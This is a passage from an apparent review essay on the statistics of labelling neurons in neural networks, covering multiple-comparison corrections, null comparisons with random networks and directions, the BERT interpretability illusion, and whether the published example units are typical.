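In later language models, sentiment looks more like a pattern shared across many activations than a single neuron. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction, meaning a weighted combination of activations, that separates positive from negative text. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on the Stanford film reviews. The direction is in the running total that each layer adds to. There is no particular reason to expect single numbers there to be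 meaningful, so a sentiment neuron could still exist elsewhere in these models. But a researcher who looked only for such a neuron could easily have missed the pattern.

### What removal tests miss

Removal tests can make an important unit look unimportant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so testing the rocks one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Mueller notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this exact situation in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each has some measurable effect. But neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so removing one unit at a time will tend to understate what each contributes.

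Mueller also recommends the reverse test, which is to activate a unit when it would normally be inactive and check whether the behaviour appears. Radford and colleagues did something close to this when they fixed the sentiment neuron's value. Their result is compatible with Donnelly and Roegiest's, because the neuron can influence what the model writes while other units also carry information about sentiment. The evidence for that influence would be stronger with a count of how often fixing the value worked and a comparison with other units.

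Some networks also seem to compensate for damage. Attention layers move information between words, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one can make another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same kind of compensation across ordinary text when much smaller components are removed, though the effect is imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the margin by which the model favored the right answer. Other components were already counteracting those neurons, so weakening the neurons also reduced the counteracting effect. This supports studying single neurons, because it shows that one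 or two can matter a great deal even in a modern language model.

The work of Ahmad and colleagues also supports the critics' warning about labels. They chose which components to test by looking at the words each one promotes or suppresses, and kept those linked to words for truth or falsity. The main neurons were on this list, but of the 81 other components that the main neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights, which push harder against the main neurons' answer as the signal for that answer gets stronger. A researcher who looked only at the words could have labelled all of them "truth" or "falsehood" without learning which produced the model's answer and which opposed it.

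## The case for treating every label as a statistical estimate

Labeling a neuron "sailing" after reading 20 text snippets is a kind of measurement. The snippets are a sample and the reader can make mistakes, so a different sample or reader might have led to a different label. If labels are estimates, each one needs a stated uncertainty and a null comparison, which means running the same procedure where there is no learned meaning to find and checking how often it reports one anyway. Both are needed even if the neurons are chosen at random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this argument at length.

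### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

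A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if only chance is at work. Chance alone should push about eight of 8,064 voxels past a threshold of 0.001. Sixteen passed, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold of 0.25.

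Every major analysis package already included such corrections. But Bennett and colleagues report in the journal version of the study that 26% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* didn't use one.

### How many wrong labels pass by chance

Suppose a researcher tests N labels, all of them wrong, and accepts any with p < 0.05. On average, 0.05 × N of them will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

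| Wrong labels tested | Expected to pass at p < 0.05 | Chance that at least one passes | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% | 0.0005 |
| 4,000 | 200 | almost 100% | 0.0000125 |
| 400,000 | 20,000 | almost 100% | 0.000000125 |

The last row is what a researcher would face after comparing 4,000 neurons with 100 candidate labels each.

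Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied this correction to real neurons. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records with diagnostic codes as the candidate labels. For each of four prediction tasks, they searched 2,304 neurons for the best match between a neuron and a code, then corrected for all the pairs they had searched. Two of the four best matches remained significant, with p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. The other two had p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

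The correction multiplies the raw p-value by twice the number of neurons and then by the number of codes, so the raw value that became 0.89 must have been below 0.0002. Reporting that pair without mentioning the search would have made the evidence seem very strong.

Bonferroni can be too strict, especially when the tests overlap, and then it rejects real findings. A common alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. At a rate of 5%, someone who reports 200 matches should expect up to ten to be flukes. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls this rate by giving each feature a decoy that mimics its correlations with other features but has no link of its own to the outcome of interest. A feature counts only if its measured link to the outcome is stronger than its decoy's by a wide enough margin. This can identify features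 associated with, say, positive reviews, but it doesn't establish what any of them means.

Bennett and colleagues describe a related mistake that neither correction addresses. Researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with something, then report the strength of that same correlation. The reported figure is too high because the selection favours voxels whose correlation was raised by random noise. The same problem arises when a reader writes a label from 20 snippets and then scores it on those 20. Scoring the label on new snippets fixes this.

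### A language model that has learned nothing

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues describe a similar demonstration with BERT. They gave the model random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. Then they averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for signs of sentiment. Several principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

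The analogy with the salmon is imperfect because the dead fish took in nothing about the photographs, so any association had to be noise. A random network still receives the review, and different words produce different activations, so a classifier may be able to tell a sentence containing "awful" from one containing "wonderful". Some of the correlations could be flukes, but the probe's accuracy probably isn't all luck. It would still be a mistake to conclude from that accuracy that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

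To test for learning, Méloux and colleagues run the same method on many copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ out of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies it is about 0.01.

They tried this on the ordinary trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Beating a coin flip, the usual standard, was therefore very weak evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and a more sensitive test might confirm it.

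### Four ways for a label to be wrong

The revised paper sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Each has a counterpart in neuron labelling.

Estimation error comes from a small or unlucky sample. In the imaginary random sample of 20 snippets that activated neuron 1402, six were about sailing. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a margin of error for figures like this:

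$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant inputs and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. With $n = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 30 percentage points, so the true share of sailing snippets could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. This bound is deliberately cautious, but a more exact calculation still gives a range of about 12% to 54%.

Searching through more labels widens the margin of error, because the formula then divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 images, an accuracy score is reliable to within 4.3 points if there is one candidate label, but only to within 7.3 points if there are 1,000.

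Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of labels instead of one. The researcher draws a new dataset from the old one, allowing repeats, and reruns the labelling method. After 100 rounds, the researcher adds labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until they account for 95 of the rounds. On an image classifier, network dissection gave fairly stable, concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text, gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Stable labels aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that answered "sailing" every time would be perfectly stable.

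Misspecification means that none of the permitted labels is right. If neuron 1402 responds to sailing, contracts and knitting, but its label must be one short phrase, every label will be poor. Examining more snippets will only help researchers find the best of these poor labels. They can at least reveal the problem by reporting how well the chosen label predicts the neuron's activation.

A p-value cannot replace that figure. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, worry that the low scores typical of network dissection could be random, so they test whether images containing a concept activate a unit more than images without it. This helps rule out chance results, but with enough data even a weak label becomes statistically significant. Suppose an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it only 52% of the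 time. With 10,000 images of each kind, the p-value would be about one in a million.

Non-identifiability means that two or more explanations fit all the evidence equally well. In Freiesleben's sweater example, "sweater" and "sweater texture" get identical scores as long as no photograph shows one without the other.

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component is enough without the other, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. The explanations "A does the job" and "B does the job" therefore both get perfect scores, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. The reverse test that Mueller recommends shows that both components matter, because forcing either A or B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output. For the sweater neuron, the most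 that a researcher can justify before testing garment and texture separately is "sweaters or their texture".

Resampling can show that a result varies, but it can't fully explain why. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the data used to find circuits in three language models. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Several circuits might explain the behaviour equally well, or the variation might be noise that more data would remove.

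In the last kind of failure, the researcher measures one thing and claims another. Knauer and Rodner cautiously suggest that one of their two significant neurons, which matched the code for transport accidents, may encode signs of a traumatic chest injury, since its activation is also related to oxygen levels and the urgency of the case. But the p-value of 0.006 supports only the association between the neuron and the code, and the chest injury is a possible explanation for it.

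*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) suggests that gaps like this are common. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. For sparse autoencoder features, the unstated assumptions include that each feature stands for a single concept and doesn't split into simpler ones. If either is false, a label can fit its examples well and still misdescribe the feature.

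Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is across the field. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two coders again found no sections on assumptions. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear.

### What to compare a label with

Readers don't count the themes they consider and drop, so nobody knows how many comparisons a Bonferroni correction should account for. A null comparison avoids this problem because the reader will search the meaningless material just as freely. There are several kinds of null comparison, and they test different things.

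- **Random sets of examples.** The researcher gives the reader 20 snippets drawn without regard to the neuron's activation. This tests how readily the reader finds themes in unrelated texts.
- **Shuffled pairings.** The researcher keeps the activations but mixes up which input each belongs to. This tests whether a label matches the neuron better than chance would allow.
- **Random directions.** The reader labels random mixtures of the layer's neurons. This tests whether individual neurons are better units of meaning than arbitrary combinations of them. The BERT annotators who found patterns about equally often in both give a reason for doubt.
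- **Randomised weights.** The researcher repeats the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, or on one with a single block of layers randomised. This tests whether training produced the pattern. Sparse autoencoders can find apparently readable features even in random networks.
- **Partly trained checkpoints.** The researcher uses copies saved during training. This tests whether the finished network's pattern goes beyond what it had already learned early on.

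"Sailing" might do much better than the random sets of examples but no better than labels for random directions. This would suggest that the theme is real and that the layer carries information about it, but that neuron 1402 has no special connection to it.

Several of these comparisons add little work for automatic methods. Méloux and colleagues point out that random rotations and shuffled labels need no retraining. Mixing in an equal number of decoys doubles the work for human readers, but that seems reasonable for a study meant to report what share of neurons is readable.

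### Where null comparisons run into trouble

A null can be too easy to beat. A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a difference between them shows that training had an effect, but not that the label is right. The labels "sailing", "boats" and "water" might all pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting dead-salmon errors "a very low bar".

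A null can also be too hard to beat. If a layer contains a lot of information about sailing, random mixtures of its neurons will pick up some of it, and a neuron that responds to sailing may not stand out. A feature that forms early in training will also look unremarkable when compared with a half-trained copy of the network that already has it. Failing to beat a null is therefore weak evidence against a label, unless the null matches the claim.

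Random layers can also pass on real structure from their inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how the language model Pythia-160m represents their names. Probes on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before any layer processes them, explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers.

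The embeddings in this test kept their trained values, so the model had learned much of the geography in the "random" network, just not in the layers under study. If a neuron in a random layer responded mostly to place names, "place names" would correctly describe its behaviour. The null is evidence only against the further claim that training built the neuron to detect place names.

Researchers cannot use any null to choose between two labels that fit equally well. For example, "sweater" and "sweater texture" would both beat random examples, random directions and random weights by the same margin.

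Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them, so Olah and Jermyn can still browse neurons and write down what they notice. The two sides disagree more about when a label becomes evidence than about how to find one. A published figure with four clean neurons can easily be taken as both a hypothesis and proof of it.

Strict thresholds can create their own selection problem. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that brain images showing only the significant regions make weaker responses look like no response at all. They recommend showing all the results, with the significant regions outlined and weaker results progressively faded. Interpretability researchers could likewise publish the scores of all 4,000 neurons in a layer, including those that failed the test.

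## Do readers find patterns that are not there?

The sentences that most activate neuron 221, in the last layer of the language model BERT, follow a different pattern in each of three corpora. In a corpus of questions, they are about song lyrics. On Wikipedia, they describe historical events and tend to begin with dates. In a corpus of books, they describe someone taking an object out of a container. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would see consistent examples and have little reason to doubt a label based on them.

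In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) call this an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something far more complex. The three labels conflict only if each is taken as the neuron's whole meaning. Each could accurately describe the sentences its reader saw, and the neuron could be polysemantic, responding to all three themes. So neuron 221 shows that a label can be badly incomplete, but it doesn't show that readers invent patterns. Testing that would require giving readers sentences that have nothing in common.

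### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with sentences from four corpora. BERT's last layer turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the whole sentence, and a "neuron" in this study is one position on that list. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the ten sentences with the highest values for a neuron, the ten furthest along a random direction, or ten drawn at random. The annotators did not know whether the sentences in a set had been chosen for their high values or at random.

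| | Neurons (25 sets) | Random directions (33 sets) | Random sentences (29 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators found a pattern | 80% | 82% | 14% |
| Only one did | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| Neither did | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| Average strength of the patterns, out of ten | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

The annotators found patterns far more often in the neurons' sentences than in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining them. But they found patterns equally often in the sentences for random directions, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own, and those patterns were about as strong as the neurons' patterns.

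### How much a pattern is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It divides the probability of the observation under the first explanation by its probability under the second. When both annotators find a pattern, the ratio for "these are a neuron's top sentences" against "these are random sentences" is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.14} \approx 5.7.$$

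If both annotators find a pattern in a set, that is useful but not overwhelming evidence that the set came from a neuron. For a set drawn at random from equal numbers of neuron sets and random sets, it raises the probability from 50% to about 85%. If only one set in ten came from a neuron, it would raise the probability from 10% to about 39%.

The ratio for a neuron against a random direction is

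$$\frac{0.80}{0.82} \approx 0.98.$$

A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither explanation, and this ratio is about as close to 1 as a study of this size could get. The patterns are mostly real properties of the sentences, but finding one is not evidence that the neuron is special.

The samples are small, and the study gives no confidence intervals, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. The 14% for random sentences is four sets out of 29, so an exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 32%. The gap between neurons and random sentences is still far too large to be due to chance. Random directions scored about two percentage points higher than neurons, but the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Neurons could therefore be noticeably more readable than random directions, and 25 sets of one and 33 of the other are too few to show it.

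### What a single reader would find

Most neuron labels come from one reader, so it helps to work out how often one of these annotators would have found a pattern alone. Someone who picked one of the two at random would get a "yes" every time both found a pattern, and half the time when only one did. For random sentences, this gives

$$14\% + \frac{38\%}{2} = 33\%.$$

By this calculation, a single reader found a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences and in 84% of the sets for neurons. The likelihood ratio for neurons against random sentences is about 2.5 with one reader and 5.7 with two, so the second reader more than doubles the strength of the evidence.

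The earlier example of a layer with 4,000 meaningless neurons assumed that a quick look would wrongly pass 5% of them. At the rates in this study, if the neurons' top examples were no more alike than random sentences, one reader would find patterns for about 1,300 neurons, and two readers would agree that there was a pattern for about 550. The comparison isn't exact, because a researcher deciding whether a neuron deserves a label may be stricter than an annotator asked to look for patterns. The patterns in random sentences were also weaker on average, so a demanding threshold would remove some of them, but it wouldn't help to separate neurons from random directions.

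The annotators' disagreements also suggest that they imagined many of the patterns they reported in random sentences. If each had a 33% chance of finding a pattern in any random set, regardless of what the other found, both would find one in 11% of the sets and only one of them would in 44%. The actual figures were 14% and 38%, so the annotators apparently agreed little more than chance would predict about which random sets contained a pattern. For the neuron sets, the same calculation predicts that they would disagree on 27%, but they disagreed on only 8%, as one would expect if those sets usually contained a real pattern. These numbers are small, and two people who both report a pattern may have different patterns in mind.

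Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. If two research groups each relied on one annotator, they could report very different shares of interpretable neurons for the same network. This matters a lot for a claim such as "60% of these neurons are interpretable", but less for a comparison between neurons and random directions if the same annotators read both, because their habits affect both results.

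### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to narrow corpora, clusters of similar sentences in BERT's embedding space, and the annotators' imagination. These causes seem to explain different parts of the results.

The label changes because common text corpora cover only a small part of the sentences possible in English, and each tends to occupy its own region of the embedding space. Some sentences will rank highest even if nothing in the corpus activates the neuron much. A neuron labeled from its top Wikipedia sentences may respond more strongly to something that encyclopedias never contain. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Checking a label on a second corpus would therefore have a good chance of showing that it was incomplete, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on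 several datasets for this reason.

The clusters explain why random directions do so well. Without them, sentences with a high value on one number could differ in every other respect. The standard version of BERT represents a sentence with 768 numbers. If these were independent, each with a variance of 1, there would be no clusters, and the average squared distance between two random sentences would be 2 × 768 = 1,536. Two sentences with the same very high value for neuron 221 would still differ on the other 767 numbers, so their average squared distance would be 2 × 767 = 1,534. They would be almost as far apart as any other pair, and a reader shown ten such sentences would probably find them unrelated.

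Real embeddings form clusters. BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences that begin with dates may form one cluster and sentences about songs another. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from whichever cluster extends furthest that way. A reader who gets ten sentences from the same cluster will find a real theme. But the cluster would be there whether or not the network used that direction for anything, and many other directions would lead to the same cluster.

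Bolukbasi and colleagues assess this with a locality score, which measures how tightly the sentences in a set cluster in the embedding space. If they cluster very tightly, a label such as "sentences that begin with dates" may describe a region of BERT's embedding space rather than the neuron the researcher used to find them.

The annotators imagined the patterns they found in random sentences, and imagination probably raised the other figures a little too. But it can't explain why both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the sets for random sentences but 82% of the sets for random directions. Clustering explains that difference much better. Readers sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and a lone reader does so quite often, but the more common mistake in this study would have been to notice a real pattern and attribute it to the neuron.

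A second reader is a good check against imagined patterns, but two careful readers will both notice that ten sentences begin with dates, and both may call neuron 221 a "date neuron". Testing the label on more sentences from the same corpus may not help, because new sentences that begin with dates will probably fall in the same clump and activate the neuron too. The label would predict the neuron's activations quite accurately on Wikipedia but fail on song lyrics.

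### Whether these were neurons at all

One objection is that the study was unlikely to find a difference between neurons and random directions, because the positions in BERT's final embedding aren't neurons in the usual sense. BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its final embedding comes from the end of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

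In theory, the individual positions in the residual stream are arbitrary. Write the stream as $x$, and suppose a layer reads it through weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and writes its results back through $W_{\text{out}}$. Someone could rotate the whole stream with a rotation $R$, so that every position became a mixture of the old ones, and adjust the weights to compensate. The layer would then read

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

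which is exactly what it read before. If it also wrote through $RW_{\text{out}}$, and every other layer made the same adjustment, the model would produce the same output, although position 221 would now mean something else. (This leaves out a normalising step that treats the positions separately.)

The same trick doesn't work inside MLPs, the layers that process each token separately. They apply a rule such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to each number individually. If two neurons have the values 3 and −2, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become about 3.5 and 0.7, which ReLU doesn't change. The rotated network would compute something different, so the original neurons matter to how the network works.

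*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of directions like this a "privileged basis", and argues that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if the neuron belongs to one. It lists MLP neurons and the neurons of image networks as privileged, but not the residual stream. On this view, the 25 neurons in the BERT study were themselves more or less random directions, so one should expect the two figures, 80% and 82%, to be close.

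This is a strong objection to using the study against curve detectors, which are neurons in an image network. Other evidence also suggests that image networks differ on this point, since Bau and colleagues' scores for matching units with concepts fell when they replaced the units with rotated mixtures. But the objection only answers the claim that neurons are no better than random directions. It doesn't affect the finding that a lone reader sees patterns in a third of random sets, because those sets don't involve neurons. It also gives researchers another reason to worry about clustering. If arbitrary directions can produce convincing labels 82% of the time, a convincing label can't show that an MLP neuron is better than an arbitrary direction, even if there are good theoretical reasons to think it is.

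The theory isn't quite right about the residual stream either, because individual positions are special in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) rules out the normalising step and rounding errors in the arithmetic as causes, and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of the update separately for each weight.

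### Reading only the strongest activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, accept that the choice of dataset matters but think the illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the most strongly activating sentences. When they checked ways of scoring labels, they found that a score based only on top examples can't be used to distinguish a correct label from one that is too general.

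*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example of a label that is too general. One feature activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic method still gives a high score to an explanation that covers every use of "stop", though the feature does not activate on most of them. The illusion with neuron 221 is slightly different, because the label "historical events" is too narrow and leaves out the songs and the containers. That label may also be too broad if the neuron does not activate on most historical events.

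Reading examples from the whole activation range would probably have helped with neuron 221, if the researcher had first pooled the corpora. The pooled top ten might all come from Wikipedia, if the neuron's values were highest there, and the label would look perfect. The songs and containers should appear further down the list. But a wider sample from a single corpus can only show what that corpus contains, so someone who read a thousand Wikipedia sentences from across the range could still miss a response to how novelists describe a person reaching into a bag.

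Oikarinen and colleagues have identified a real weakness in the study, but fixing it wouldn't solve the problem of narrow corpora. We also don't know how a wider sample would change the comparison with random directions. Neurons might be more consistent than random directions over their whole range, in which case the match at the top would be misleading, or both might become equally hard to read. We can't tell which from Bolukbasi and colleagues' data. Oikarinen and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no study with human readers had yet used a score that passes their checks, and that such a study would be valuable.

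### Newer models

Bolukbasi and colleagues left replication to future work. Five years later, nobody seems to have repeated the full design, with blind human readers and both kinds of random set, on a newer language model. Several studies have tested parts of the design.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the positions in the residual stream are special. The researchers studied 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. None has more than three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but on the whole they are much newer than BERT. For each of several properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the researchers found the single position whose activation correlated with it best, then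 measured that correlation again on new examples. They then rotated the stream at random and repeated the search.

Rotating the positions lowered the correlations by between 0.018 and 0.054, depending on the kind of property. Rotation would make no difference if the positions were arbitrary. For every kind of property, at least nine of the 12 models did better with their original positions. The original positions also predicted the activations of other language models slightly better than rotated ones did, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25. This advantage was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training, so the models seem to learn most of it.

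However, the original positions did far worse than the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find. They conclude that the positions are "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from ideal.

This is fairly consistent with the BERT study. A difference of a few hundredths in a correlation is convincing across 12 models and thousands of examples, but someone reading ten sentences would almost certainly miss it. A study with 25 neurons and 33 random directions would probably miss it too. The claim that positions in the residual stream are no better than random directions is therefore strictly false, at least for these models, but a researcher who judges them by reading top examples would see little difference. De Varda and colleagues add that a position can carry more information than a random direction without having a single meaning. They also note that the original positions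 come much closer to the best rotation in image networks, which is another reason not to apply the BERT result to those networks.

MLP neurons may be better candidates for meaningful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. About 100 of them were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. This evidence comes from interventions, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding a theme in a list of sentences. It shows that particular neurons matter for a task, but not how often a reader would label them correctly.

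Some evidence also suggests that human readers can tell better units from worse ones. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features averaged 52.8. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features and also found the neurons significantly less interpretable. The neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. These gaps wouldn't exist if readers could find an equally good explanation for anything. But neither comparison includes random directions or random sentences, so a score of 52.8 is hard to interpret, and some of it could still come from clustering.

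Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did include random directions. They used a language model instead of human readers to score 150 sparse autoencoder features, 150 random directions and 150 ordinary positions in the residual stream. The features scored far higher than either of the other two. This suggests that some directions are easier to describe than random ones, even though BERT's positions weren't.

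Beating random directions in a trained model does not show how much of the pattern comes from the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes a feature from a network whose weights were all randomised except for the embeddings. The feature is active on the token "lat" in each of its top examples, including "latimes" in a web address and "superlativeness" in "blunt in a retailer you superlativeness". This pattern is real and easy to notice. As with the place names in Pythia-160m, the trained embeddings were enough to produce it, even though the layers had learned nothing.

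### An experiment that would settle it

The BERT study could be repeated on the MLP neurons of a recent language model, with a large mixture of corpora instead of four separate ones. The most useful addition would be a direct test of clustering, using a set made up of one random text and the nine texts whose activations in the same layer are most similar to its own. The choice of texts doesn't depend on any single unit, so any theme in them must come from the way the model arranges its inputs.

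The experiment would need six kinds of set:

- a neuron's ten strongest examples
- ten examples from across the neuron's activation range
- the ten strongest examples for a random direction in the same layer
- ten examples from across that direction's range
- a random text and its nine nearest neighbours
- ten random texts

The same readers should see all six kinds in a mixed order, without knowing which is which, and should be allowed to answer that there is no pattern. Readers who report a pattern should then try to pick which of several new texts belong with the set, so that a vague theme such as "things people do" earns no credit.

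The study would also have to be much larger than the original. A researcher needs about 300 sets of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%. With two readers per set, that makes 3,600 readings, or about 120 hours of work at two minutes each. Most research groups could manage this, and it is little time compared with the months that Cammarata and colleagues spent on curve detectors.

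If neurons do better than both the random directions and the nearest neighbours, readers can learn something about individual neurons from examples. If neurons do better only when the examples come from across the range, Oikarinen and colleagues are right that reading the top examples was a large part of the problem. If all three do equally well on both kinds of example, readers are describing how the model groups texts, and a clean set of top examples is very weak evidence about the neuron it came from.

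## Are the neurons shown like the ones left out?

If none of the 4,096 units in a layer meant anything, a single reader with the BERT study's false-pattern rate of one in three would see a clean pattern in more than 1,300 of them. A figure in a paper needs about ten, and the reader could usually find that many by looking at about 30 units, which would take an hour at two minutes each.

Suppose that 5% of the units do have clear meanings and the reader recognises all 205 of them. The reader would also find patterns in about 1,300 of the others, so only about 14% of the units that seemed to have clear meanings would actually have them. Choosing the ten most striking should raise that share, because the patterns that annotators reported in random sentences were weaker on average. Estimating the increase would require knowing how many units the researcher looked at and how many of those seemed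 clear.

Recent work still leaves this out. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a user study of only two sparse autoencoder features, one for leafless branches and one for water, which the researchers picked from among the most strongly activating. They had a practical reason for using so few, since participants took 25 minutes on average to do two. They also removed responses from participants whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague. Some of those participants may have been careless, but others may have looked properly and found nothing, and a study of readability should count them.

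### Hand-picked units against random ones

The direct way to check whether published units are typical is to test them alongside units that nobody chose. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this with InceptionV1, the network that contains the curve detectors.

Ten people familiar with image networks took part. For each unit, they saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to pick the one that activates it strongly. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualisation.

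The experiment covered 45 units. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 at random, four from each of nine blocks of the network, and hand-picked the other nine for clarity, one per block. They took seven of those nine from a 2017 overview by Chris Olah and two co-authors and chose the other two themselves.

Across all the units, participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.59 for photographs, 0.18 for synthetic images). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern.

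This is decent evidence that the published InceptionV1 units weren't extreme outliers, but much weaker evidence that they were typical. Ten people and nine hand-picked units give only 90 answers for each type of reference image. Even if those answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points with photographs and nine with synthetic images. The real margins are probably wider, because ten answers about one unit give less information than ten answers about ten units. When Borowski and colleagues pooled the two types of image, the hand-picked units had a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.035), which they describe as small. So hand-picking probably had a small effect on this test.

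The two groups differed in their place in the network as well as in how the researchers chose them. Each block of InceptionV1 processes the image along four parallel branches, and all nine hand-picked units came from the same branch, while the random ones came from all four. The hand-picked units also may not have been very clear to anyone but the people who picked them. Participants rated how well the synthetic images for three hand-picked units explained the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the averages were close to neutral.

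### An easy test

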